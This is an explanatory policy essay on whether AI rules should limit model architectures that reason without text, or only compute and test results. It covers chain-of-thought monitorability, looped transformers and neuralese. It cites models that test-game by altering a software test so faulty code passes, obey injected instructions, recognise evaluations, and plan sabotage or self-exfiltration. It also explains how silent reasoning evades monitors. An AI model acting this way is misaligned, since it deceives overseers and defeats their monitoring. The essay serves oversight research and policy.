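# Should AI rules constrain model architecture, or only compute and test results?

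## Architecture, compute and evaluations: what each kind of rule governs

The architecture of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the fixed plan of its computation: its layers, how they connect, and what the model carries from one step to the next. Most rules on advanced AI leave that plan to the developer and apply instead to the amount of computing power used to train a model, or to how the finished model performs in tests. Some researchers and companies now want rules on architecture too, especially on designs that would let a model reason at length without putting the reasoning into words. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading what a model writes while it works, and such designs could leave them much less to read. The dispute became public in September 2026, when press reports linked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a technique of this kind, as Hashim recounts in *What's neuralese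 and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

### How a transformer works through a problem

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. It turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers at each position in the text with information from earlier positions, then transforms the result using the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and begins the next pass at the bottom of the stack.

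A model uses the same number of layers however difficult the problem is. *RLT(Recurrent Looped Transformer)* (2026), an explainer on a Korean developers' forum, points out that a model with *L* layers applies exactly *L* of them to predict a token, whether the text so far runs to 10 tokens or 10,000. This limits the number of sequential steps, not the total amount of arithmetic, because a layer can do many calculations in parallel. But a layer cannot use a result that a higher layer has yet to produce.

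A transformer can do more steps in sequence if it writes out its working before answering. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a person can work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then add the two to get 4,042. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformer has only enough layers for one product or one addition per pass, though real models can do considerably more. It would fail if it had to answer at once, because the addition needs both products. If it can write first, it can write 282, then 3,760, and then add them, because each new pass reads all the text so far. This written working is called the model's chain of thought. In a model of *L* layers, a single pass allows *L* steps in sequence, and a chain of *n* tokens allows up to *n* × *L*.

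In a transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text the model generates at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several institutes, explains why. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model keeps many of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens and uses them in later passes, but that information also moves only upward. Information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the token that the model outputs and then takes back in as input.

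The paper adds to this structural claim the observation that models learn from human writing to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, so people can by default understand the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues call the combination the externalized reasoning property. The structural claim follows from the architecture and holds as long as the architecture stays the same, but the observation describes present models, and further training could make it less true without any change of architecture. The property also does not guarantee that the text contains everything relevant, because a model can do a short piece of harmful reasoning inside one pass and write only harmless sentences. Monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, its actions or both, therefore depends only partly on architecture.

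### Recurrence, latent reasoning and memory

Proposals for architectural rules centre on three properties, each of which affects how much of a model's work has to pass through readable text.

Recurrence, or recurrent depth, means passing internal results through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. A model built this way is called a looped transformer. If the middle 20 layers of a 60-layer model run four times instead of once, the model performs 60 + (3 × 20) = 120 layers' worth of sequential work per token. Looping is attractive because it adds this depth without adding weights. However, *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains from extra loops shrink quickly and can turn into losses, which is why earlier work typically stopped at two. The paper attributes the problem in large models to internal values that grow unstable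 with each pass, and to the way many of these models send each token to only a few of their many specialised sub-networks. When such models are looped, the same few sub-networks tend to be used on every pass. The paper proposes remedies for both problems.

Much smaller models can already benefit from far more loops. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes a fault in looped models in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results, and adds a connection that learns which earlier results to keep. With this connection, a model of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps. A tiny puzzle-solver is weak evidence about large language models, but it shows that an operator can increase the number of loops after training. A rule that capped recurrence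 would therefore have to specify whose setting counts.

Latent reasoning, which some researchers call neuralese, is reasoning carried out in a model's internal numbers instead of in text. Every transformer does a little of it within each pass. The designs in dispute also feed an internal state from the model's last layers back to its first, where otherwise only a token would go, so information can return to the first layers without being put into words. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, whereas an internal state is a list of thousands of numbers and can carry far more information, so these designs are plausibly more efficient.

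Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, describes a design of this sort. The part of the model that generates text receives its own final state from the previous token along with the token itself. If that part has *L* layers, then after *t* tokens the longest path through it has crossed *t* × *L* layers, although the work per token stays constant. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the path can cross 12,000 layers in sequence without having to pass through text, compared with 12 in an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. Such a model still prints a token at every step, and its output might look much like any other model's, but its reasoning no longer depends on what it prints. Zhang states that any real gains in reasoning have yet to be established, so the paper shows only what the design makes possible. Researchers who want to regulate by quantity try to measure this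 as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent steps a model can take without passing through something a human can read.

Looping a model a fixed number of times raises the limit on its silent reasoning, while carrying a state from token to token removes that limit. Someone could consistently tolerate fixed loops and oppose a carried state.

Memory is the least precise of the three properties, because the word covers several arrangements that pose different problems for an overseer. A model that works on a task over several days may save notes in a text file that both it and a person can open later. Latent memory is stored information that a model, or a group of models, reuses as internal numbers. Ordinary transformers already have something like it, because they store numbers called keys and values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai,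 2026) describes how to turn these keys and values into a memory that a looped model reads selectively across its loops. An unqualified ban on latent memory would therefore cover almost every model in use, so a workable rule would need to specify what is stored, for how long, and who can reuse it. A model could also keep learning after release and store what it learns in its weights. People can't read these changes as they would read notes, and after enough changes the model in use is no longer the one that was tested.

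### Rules on inputs, results and design

Building regulations offer a parallel. A fire code may apply only to buildings above a certain floor area, which is an input that determines who has to comply. The code may require that a wall hold back fire for an hour. This is a performance rule, which specifies the result a product must achieve and leaves the design open. Or the code may require the builder to make the wall of brick to a stated thickness. This is a design rule, which specifies how a product must be built.

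The most common input rule in AI law is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers face heavier duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

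New York's original law identified large developers by their spending on compute. A company qualified if it had spent over $5 million on any one frontier model and over $100 million on all of them together, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The legislature then dropped the spending test, and the amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

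Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in July 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed "systemic risk" once its training had used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, still describes it as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

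Developers may exceed any of these figures, but under the California and New York laws, doing so brings duties. For large developers, many of those duties concern results. They must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess whether a model has them, and publish a summary of the findings. This is a performance rule only in a weak sense, since the developer chooses the thresholds. The compute rule applies first and determines who must test, and the test results then determine what happens next. Compute is suited to deciding who must test because a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's statute provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, and the criteria include whether developers can tell beforehand if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

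### What thresholds and tests miss

The number of training operations is a poor guide to capability when developers learn to get more from each operation. Bai's looped design matched the prediction quality of a conventional 700-million-parameter model with 1.7 times the token efficiency, or roughly 40% less training text. The saving in operations is probably smaller, since looping adds work for each token, and He and colleagues call the benefit to large models unclear when compute is held equal. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves a clearer gap. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Training totals also omit the loops that an operator adds at run time, which Liu found improve the model. California's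 legislature foresaw some of this and included a finding in the statute that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

Tests have the advantage of measuring behaviour directly, but they measure it only under test conditions. Korbak and colleagues observe that models sometimes know they are being evaluated and that this can affect how they behave. They cite work from March 2025 on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that often recognised alignment tests. A good score from such a model may reveal little about how it behaves outside tests. They also recommend reading the chain of thought to notice when a test is unrepresentative. If they are right, performance rules depend on a feature of design more than they appear to, because a model that reasoned silently could recognise a test and leave no written sign of it. But design rules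 alone would not address what a compliant model can do, and some dangerous acts may take too little reasoning for the chain of thought to reveal them.

### The question and the four positions

Defenders of the present laws would keep compute thresholds and published safety frameworks. They argue, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) does, that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Advocates of architectural limits would restrict designs that let models reason at length without text, before developers come to depend on them. Supporters of performance rules would let developers build as they like, provided that each model passes tests of its behaviour and of how well overseers can monitor it. Advocates of disclosure would have developers report the relevant features of their architectures now, and would wait to set any limits until there is better evidence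 on where to set them.

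## What current laws and company frameworks say about architecture

European law requires developers to document the architecture of a general-purpose model but leaves the choice of architecture to them. Some laws and company policies also require a model to be reassessed after certain changes. Two industry provisions go further. A trade body discourages designs that let models reason at length without text, and Microsoft has drafted a ban on such reasoning for its own models.

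### Disclosure

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as published in July 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising such models. An annex requires this documentation to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, design specifications, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. A second annex requires the developer to describe the architecture to companies that build products on the model. Neither annex gives the public a right to see the description.

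The Act exempts many open models from this paperwork if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture, but not models with systemic risk. The public can therefore learn about the architecture of many open models, while descriptions of closed models go only to regulators and business customers.

How much a regulator learns depends on how detailed the description of the architecture must be. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, includes a documentation form. The form suggests about 20 words for the architecture and gives a transformer as an example. A developer could truthfully write "a transformer" for a conventional model, for one that runs its middle layers four times, and for Zhang's design, which carries an internal state from one token to the next. The regulator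 could not tell from that answer which model can reason at length without text.

The Act itself requires more detail than the form's short answer. A developer that feeds an internal state back to the first layers has surely made a key design choice, and the annex requires developers to explain such choices. Article 91 also lets the Commission request further information. The AI Office could probably find out about loops, carried states and latent memory without amending the Act, but only if it knew to ask about them.

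The Code has a separate safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it send the AI Office a report on each model that describes the architecture at a high level and explains how the model differs from their others on the market. They also keep a more detailed description on file. The chapter lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure that developers might adopt. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

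California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish certain details before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. These are the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The required disclosures do not include architecture. New York's amended law closely follows California's on what developers must publish. It differs mainly in enforcement, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

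One part of the California statute bears indirectly on readable reasoning. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a new design left less written reasoning to inspect, developers might notice fewer of these incidents and so report fewer, even if the models were no safer.

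### Changes that trigger a new assessment

A stronger provision would require a developer to reassess a model because its architecture had changed, and the Code of Practice comes close to this. It allows a lighter assessment if a new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability and have no known differences from the earlier one, including in architecture, that could foreseeably raise the risk. A developer that moved from an ordinary transformer to one with a carried state would therefore have to consider whether the new design made the model harder to oversee, though it could still conclude that the difference did not matter.

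Under the Code, a developer should also update its report on a model when the original case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, access to new tools or more computing power at run time. The last example seems to cover the extra loops that an operator adds after training, which compute thresholds miss.

European rules are weaker when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifying company takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, a figure the Commission calls indicative. This threshold suits ordinary fine-tuning, where more training roughly means more change, but converting a model's architecture can change it a great deal with little computing power. For example, a company that uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations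 to convert a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ into a looped model has used only 5% of the original total, yet it may have multiplied the number of steps the model can take before it outputs any text.

California lets large developers decide which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report, but they must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A developer could name a change of architecture as one of its criteria, and the state could then enforce that criterion, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

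Company frameworks have mostly been based on capability. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company's Preparedness Framework covers the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards needed as those risks rise. The April 2025 version of that framework applied to new frontier models, to updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and to changes in deployment that made earlier safety reports inapplicable. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements to it. Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for better methods, so it would rise with a more efficient architecture but would not reflect how readable that architecture is.

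Companies often revise their frameworks, so the 2024 and 2025 versions show how they approached the problem at the time, not necessarily what binds them now. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat, such as a biological weapon attack. xAI's August 2025 framework set a target that its model lie in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Both are self-imposed performance rules, which a model of any design could satisfy.

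The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied more openly on models' written reasoning. It proposed automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought as a first safeguard against the possibility that the model might reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. It also said the company would need other safeguards if a model later became able to reason effectively in ways people could not monitor.

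Rules triggered only by increased capability can miss changes that weaken a safeguard of this kind. Suppose a developer replaces a model with another that scores the same on every test of dangerous capability but does much of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. Such a rule would require no new assessment, although the developer's monitor would lose access to much of the model's reasoning. To catch the change, the rule would also have to require developers to check whether the new design had weakened any safeguards. OpenAI's provision on inapplicable safety reports came close to this, but it covered changes in how the company deployed a model.

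### Models that keep learning after release

Deciding when to reassess a model is even harder if it learns after release, because it keeps changing. Regulators of other products have handled this by either approving a range of changes in advance or requiring the model to stay fixed.

The AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs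 to its later operation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the agency recommended that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing each update only if the software missed no more strokes than before on a fixed set of test cases. It could then make those updates without a new application each time. A change outside the plan would generally need its own review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

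The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more restrictive. Its March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a pilot or controller or work in a team with one. It applies only to models that learn during development and are frozen when the agency approves them, which excludes learning in operation. An airline could still use a system that improves, but only through new versions that someone has checked before they reach the aircraft.

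None of these rules was written for general-purpose agents, and the approach of the AI Act and the FDA would be hard to extend to them. The stroke detector has a single task, so its manufacturer can say in advance what will change and how to test it. An agent that spends months inside a company, picking up methods from each project, may learn things its developer could not have listed beforehand, even if the developer could describe how it learns. Aviation's approach avoids this problem by stopping the learning, but that would also remove much of what makes such an agent attractive.

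The law is also unclear about which kinds of memory count as learning. A recital to the AI Act describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. An agent that updates its weights plainly fits that description. An agent that keeps its weights fixed but writes notes to a text file may fit it too, since the notes change what it does next. However, a person can read those notes and delete the bad ones. Latent memory also leaves the weights fixed, but it consists of stored numbers that a person can't read and correct in this way. A rule about continued learning that did not distinguish these cases would treat the most readable kind of memory the same as the least readable.

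### A preference for written reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, addresses architecture in its January 2026 issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods, which study what a model's internal numbers mean, offer similar insight. The brief draws on the argument of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which has the same main title.

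The Forum cautiously calls it "plausible" that monitorability depends on this feature of present architectures, particularly when the monitored reasoning is difficult. It accepts that interpretability might one day replace or improve on the chain of thought, but judges current methods inadequate. For now, it says, developers should count the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning. The Forum also warns that reading the chain of thought will miss harms that require no complex reasoning, and that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. It therefore recommends monitoring as one layer of defence among several.

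Read strictly, a preference that holds only "all else equal" constrains developers very little. They are interested in latent reasoning because they hope it will make models cheaper or more capable. If it does, all else is not equal, and the preference would never apply to the designs most likely to spread.

The Forum gives the preference some weight, however, by also recommending that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature and use measurements of it to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. Its example is a developer that turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. The Forum does not say how much performance is worth giving up, and it adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. A developer could therefore adopt a latent-reasoning design that brought a large performance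 gain and still claim to have followed the advice, provided it had weighed the loss of monitorability.

The brief also cautions developers against training a chain of thought to look good, since the text might then no longer reflect what the model is doing. For the same reason, the Forum stops short of recommending that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because publication could create pressure to tidy it up. The Forum wants developers to run standard monitorability tests and report the results where appropriate. This complicates any scheme that relies on outside scrutiny, because outsiders would see a score but not the reasoning behind it.

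The preference is voluntary, but it could acquire some legal force through the courts. American judges often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although they can find the whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied them. A court judging whether an AI developer had taken reasonable care could consider that the industry's own body had called latent reasoning a significant drawback for oversight. The developer's obvious defence would be that the preference applies only "all else equal".

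### Microsoft's draft ban

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). It also bars them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026).

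The ban had no practical effect when Microsoft published it. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the principles to train its models and had opened them to public consultation. Microsoft planned to publish a revised code towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. The ban also covers only Microsoft's own models, and the company can change it.

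How much the ban covers depends on what counts as neuralese. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) summarises the definition in a later Microsoft report as AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. That is much broader than latent reasoning. A model with a conventional architecture could fall under it by drifting into a written shorthand that nobody else understands. Taken literally, the definition would also cover the hidden computation that any transformer does within a single pass, and so every transformer Microsoft makes. The company must mean to allow some of this computation, so the ban needs a limit that the word "unintelligible" does not provide.

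Putting the ban in a code of conduct raises another difficulty. Woollacott describes the code as a set of principles on which Microsoft plans to train its models. Training can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, and perhaps to keep its written reasoning clear. It cannot stop a looped model from looping, because the engineers built the loop into the architecture. To exclude latent reasoning, the ban must bind the people who choose the architecture as well as the model they train. Otherwise it is only a rule about behaviour, and a model could break it on every forward pass with no way to comply.

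The half of the ban that covers communication may be the more demanding. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that exchanged internal numbers instead of words finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. If similar gains carried over to commercial systems, Microsoft would be giving them up. Developers can also connect agents this way without changing how any one of them reasons, so a rule that covered only the architecture of single models would not apply.

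Even full compliance would not guarantee that people understood what agents were telling each other. Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time by the end, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Each group had given ordinary English words meanings of its own. Baronchelli concludes that overseers will have to read agents' words alongside their actions. A guessing game is far simpler than commercial work, so the experiment shows that such meanings can arise, but not how often they would mislead an overseer in practice.

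### What legislators might add

In December 2026, Microsoft published proposals for legislation, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), that do not simply ask governments to copy its ban. They call for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as a system becomes more capable and works with less human direction. They also call for legislators to give governments powers in advance that could be applied step by step, from demanding information and tests to restricting access to computing power.

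Microsoft's report sets out five steps for federal lawmakers, listed in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026), and none of them would ban a specific design. The first would place legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. In the executive summary, Microsoft calls more mildly for an evidence-based conversation about whether such capabilities should be off-limits. Under either wording, any limit would apply to what a system can do.

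Baronchelli reports that Microsoft wants advanced agents to be given more autonomy in research and development only if they can be monitored. The company also calls for independent evidence of what agents do, since a model's account of its actions may be false. Under such a rule, a developer could build a model that uses latent reasoning, which is not written out as text, but could not let it run research projects on its own unless overseers had another adequate way to monitor it. Leading developers have strong reasons to want AI that does research, so this performance rule might discourage latent reasoning more effectively than the Forum's preference does, and legislators would not have to define an architecture. The rule's effectiveness would depend on how well monitorability could be tested.

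Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warns that developers are already building models that increasingly reason internally. Scribner notes that Smith also said agents are beginning to communicate in neuralese, but did not specify which agents or how common this is. Researchers have observed such communication in controlled experiments. This evidence is enough to justify asking developers what they are building, but it does little to help legislators decide how strict a limit should be.

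A bill under negotiation in the US Senate would address model design more generally. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. By mid-September 2026, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

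A duty like this mentions design but is closer to a performance rule, because it sets the goal and leaves the means to the developer. It could still affect architecture if officials or judges decided that a responsible developer would not have chosen a design its staff could not monitor. Developers would then learn the limit case by case. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its final wording, it could replace California's and New York's disclosure duties as well as add to them.

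California legislators have proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). These auditors could learn how a model carries information from one step to the next, which companies don't currently have to include in the state's transparency reports. Their authority to object to what they found would depend on the standard the legislature gave them to apply.

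## The case for limiting architectures that reason without text

Auditors of the kind California has proposed would need a standard to apply. Advocates of architectural limits suggest a simple one, which is that developers should not build models that can reason at length without text. They accept that written reasoning is often incomplete and sometimes misleading. But they argue that overseers have few better ways to catch serious misbehaviour, and that competing developers will probably abandon written reasoning unless something stops them.

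### Why serious misbehaviour should leave a written trace

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write its reasoning down. It may be unable to complete the task otherwise, or training may have given it the habit. The case for a limit rests mainly on the first reason, because a model that needs the text can't leave it out and still finish the task. Further training could remove a habit, and a model might suppress one if it learned that someone was reading.

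The argument is that the worst things a model could do, such as copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging research unnoticed, probably take a lot of planning. An ordinary transformer has to use text to work out any plan too long for one forward pass. If people can read that text, a monitor has a chance to flag the plan before the model acts.

Suppose a plan takes 500 dependent steps and a model can take 100 in one pass. The model needs at least five passes, so it must write intermediate results as text at least four times. If looping raised the limit to 200 steps per pass, three passes would be enough and the model would have to write intermediate results only twice. At 500 steps per pass, or with an internal state carried from token to token, it would not have to write down any of the plan.

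Models have often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that included "Let's sabotage" and, from a model that had fallen for planted instructions, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a model that wrote that it planned to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. These cases show that monitoring can work, but altering a test probably takes little planning, so the model may have written down its intention only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far is due to models needing to write out their reasoning.

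Comparing easy and hard tasks gives better evidence that models need written reasoning for the hard ones. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak cites research from Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR suggesting that written reasoning reflects a model's actual reasoning more faithfully as tasks get harder. Korbak thinks researchers have overstated how unfaithful it is by concentrating on tasks that models could do without writing anything.

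An architecture can require a model to write out its reasoning, but whether people can understand the text depends on training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, may let the wording drift away from ordinary English. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more without a chain of thought after some architectural changes, and also after better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contained. An architectural limit would therefore remove only one of the causes of the decline in how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

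Advocates can reply that developers may be able to repair damage done by training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor and trained them further, rewarding text that was informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. An opponent might say that similar training could also keep a latent-reasoning model's text informative. Perhaps it could, but the model would be writing that text out of habit, and overseers would have lost the stronger guarantee that comes from a model needing text to reason.

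A limit on architecture alone also leaves developers free to experiment with training. Korbak and colleagues worry that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought exactly as it is could rule out useful methods, such as directly rewarding a model for reasoning in safer ways. A rule against long reasoning without text would still allow these methods.

The weakest premise is that the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this an open question, and they expect fewer tasks to require text as models become able to do more within a single forward pass. If they are right, a limit on architecture will offer less protection over time, even if every developer obeys it.

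### Why developers might give it up anyway

Without a rule, competition could push developers to give up readable reasoning, even if it helps them control their own models. Delaney and colleagues explain that a model that doesn't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost, so a developer that kept readable reasoning could lose out to one that didn't, even if everyone would be better off with readable models. How serious the problem is depends on the monitorability tax, the performance or money a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable.

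In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. A developer that keeps it readable gains 3 points because it catches more of its own models' mistakes, but it loses points to the tax. Its rival also gains 3 points because fewer accidents mean less damage to the whole industry. The table gives A's payoff followed by B's, compared with a world in which neither keeps readable reasoning.

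| Who keeps readable reasoning | Tax of 2 | Tax of 4 | Tax of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| Only A | 1, 3 | −1, 3 | −5, 3 |
| Only B | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | 3, −5 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a tax of 2, developer A does better by keeping readable reasoning whatever developer B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it too, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so an industry norm is enough, and it would only confirm what both developers would have chosen anyway.

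With a tax of 4, each developer does better by dropping readable reasoning, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and get 0, although they could have had 2 each by keeping it. A voluntary agreement would help if each developer could soon tell when the other had broken it. A developer that cheated would gain 1 point for every round it went unnoticed, then lose 2 in every round after the agreement collapsed. With a tax of 5, it would gain 2 points a round by cheating and lose only 1 a round afterwards. Agreements therefore become more fragile as the tax rises, even while both developers still want one.

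An agreement to avoid architectures that reason without text could do harm if it collapsed late. Developers would by then have far more computing power to apply to these architectures, and their models' capabilities might jump faster than overseers could adapt.

With a tax of 8, both developers prefer a world without readable reasoning, so they have no reason to agree to keep it. But the table leaves out the public. Suppose the public gains 5 points from each developer whose models remain readable. If both keep readable reasoning, the developers lose 4 points between them and the public gains 10, which justifies a law that neither developer would choose. If the tax rose above 11, the law would do more harm than good, because each developer's readable reasoning is worth 3 points to each of the two developers and 5 to the public.

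In the example, the tax is the same whether or not the rival pays it. In a real market, a developer that paid alone would also lose customers to its cheaper rival. That makes restraint by one company less likely than the table suggests, and a rule that binds everyone more valuable. Nobody knows which column is closest to reality, but *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports savings in computing power for looped models that suggest the tax could be substantial.

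### Refusing a design before training

A performance rule applies to a model only after it has been built. Supporters of an architectural limit think that is the worst time to decide whether to allow it.

A developer that rejects a latent-reasoning design before training gives up only a hoped-for gain. After training, it has paid for the training run, its staff have spent months on the model, and customers may be waiting. A bad test result is then likely to start an argument about the test. Those who want to release the model can say that the testers pushed it unrealistically hard, or that better interpretability tools make up for the missing written reasoning. Both claims are hard to settle, and the people judging them have strong reasons to favour release.

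Architecture is also harder to undo than training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model becomes less monitorable during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. But every checkpoint from a run normally has the same architecture. A developer that regretted its choice of architecture would have to pay for a new run, and would be tempted to try fine-tuning instead and declare the problem fixed.

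A reasonable objection is that colleagues and executives are easier to persuade with evidence that a design has damaged monitoring than with a theory that it will. A developer that refuses every unproven design may also give up some harmless ones.

Evidence of a new architecture's effect on silent reasoning may come too late. The architecture might improve this ability little at first but make it grow faster from one generation to the next. Suppose the first models of two designs can both do four-minute tasks without writing anything, and that this length doubles with each generation of the ordinary design and triples with each generation of the new one. After one generation the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, a gap that a rough test could easily miss. After three they are 32 and 108 minutes, and by then the developer may have built its software and later models around the new design. Trials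 on small models could give an earlier warning, but only if the effect shows up at that scale.

The strength of the timing argument depends on whether this happens, which is an empirical question. If a few months of small trials could reliably show how a design affects monitoring, developers could run them first and reject only the designs that failed.

### Misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for

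In a typical test of monitorability, testers give a model a harmful task alongside its normal work and measure how often a monitor notices. The testers have to choose the harmful task, so a good score is evidence about that kind of misbehaviour and perhaps similar kinds. Supporters of an architectural limit argue that a model might pass every such test and still misbehave in a way nobody had thought to test.

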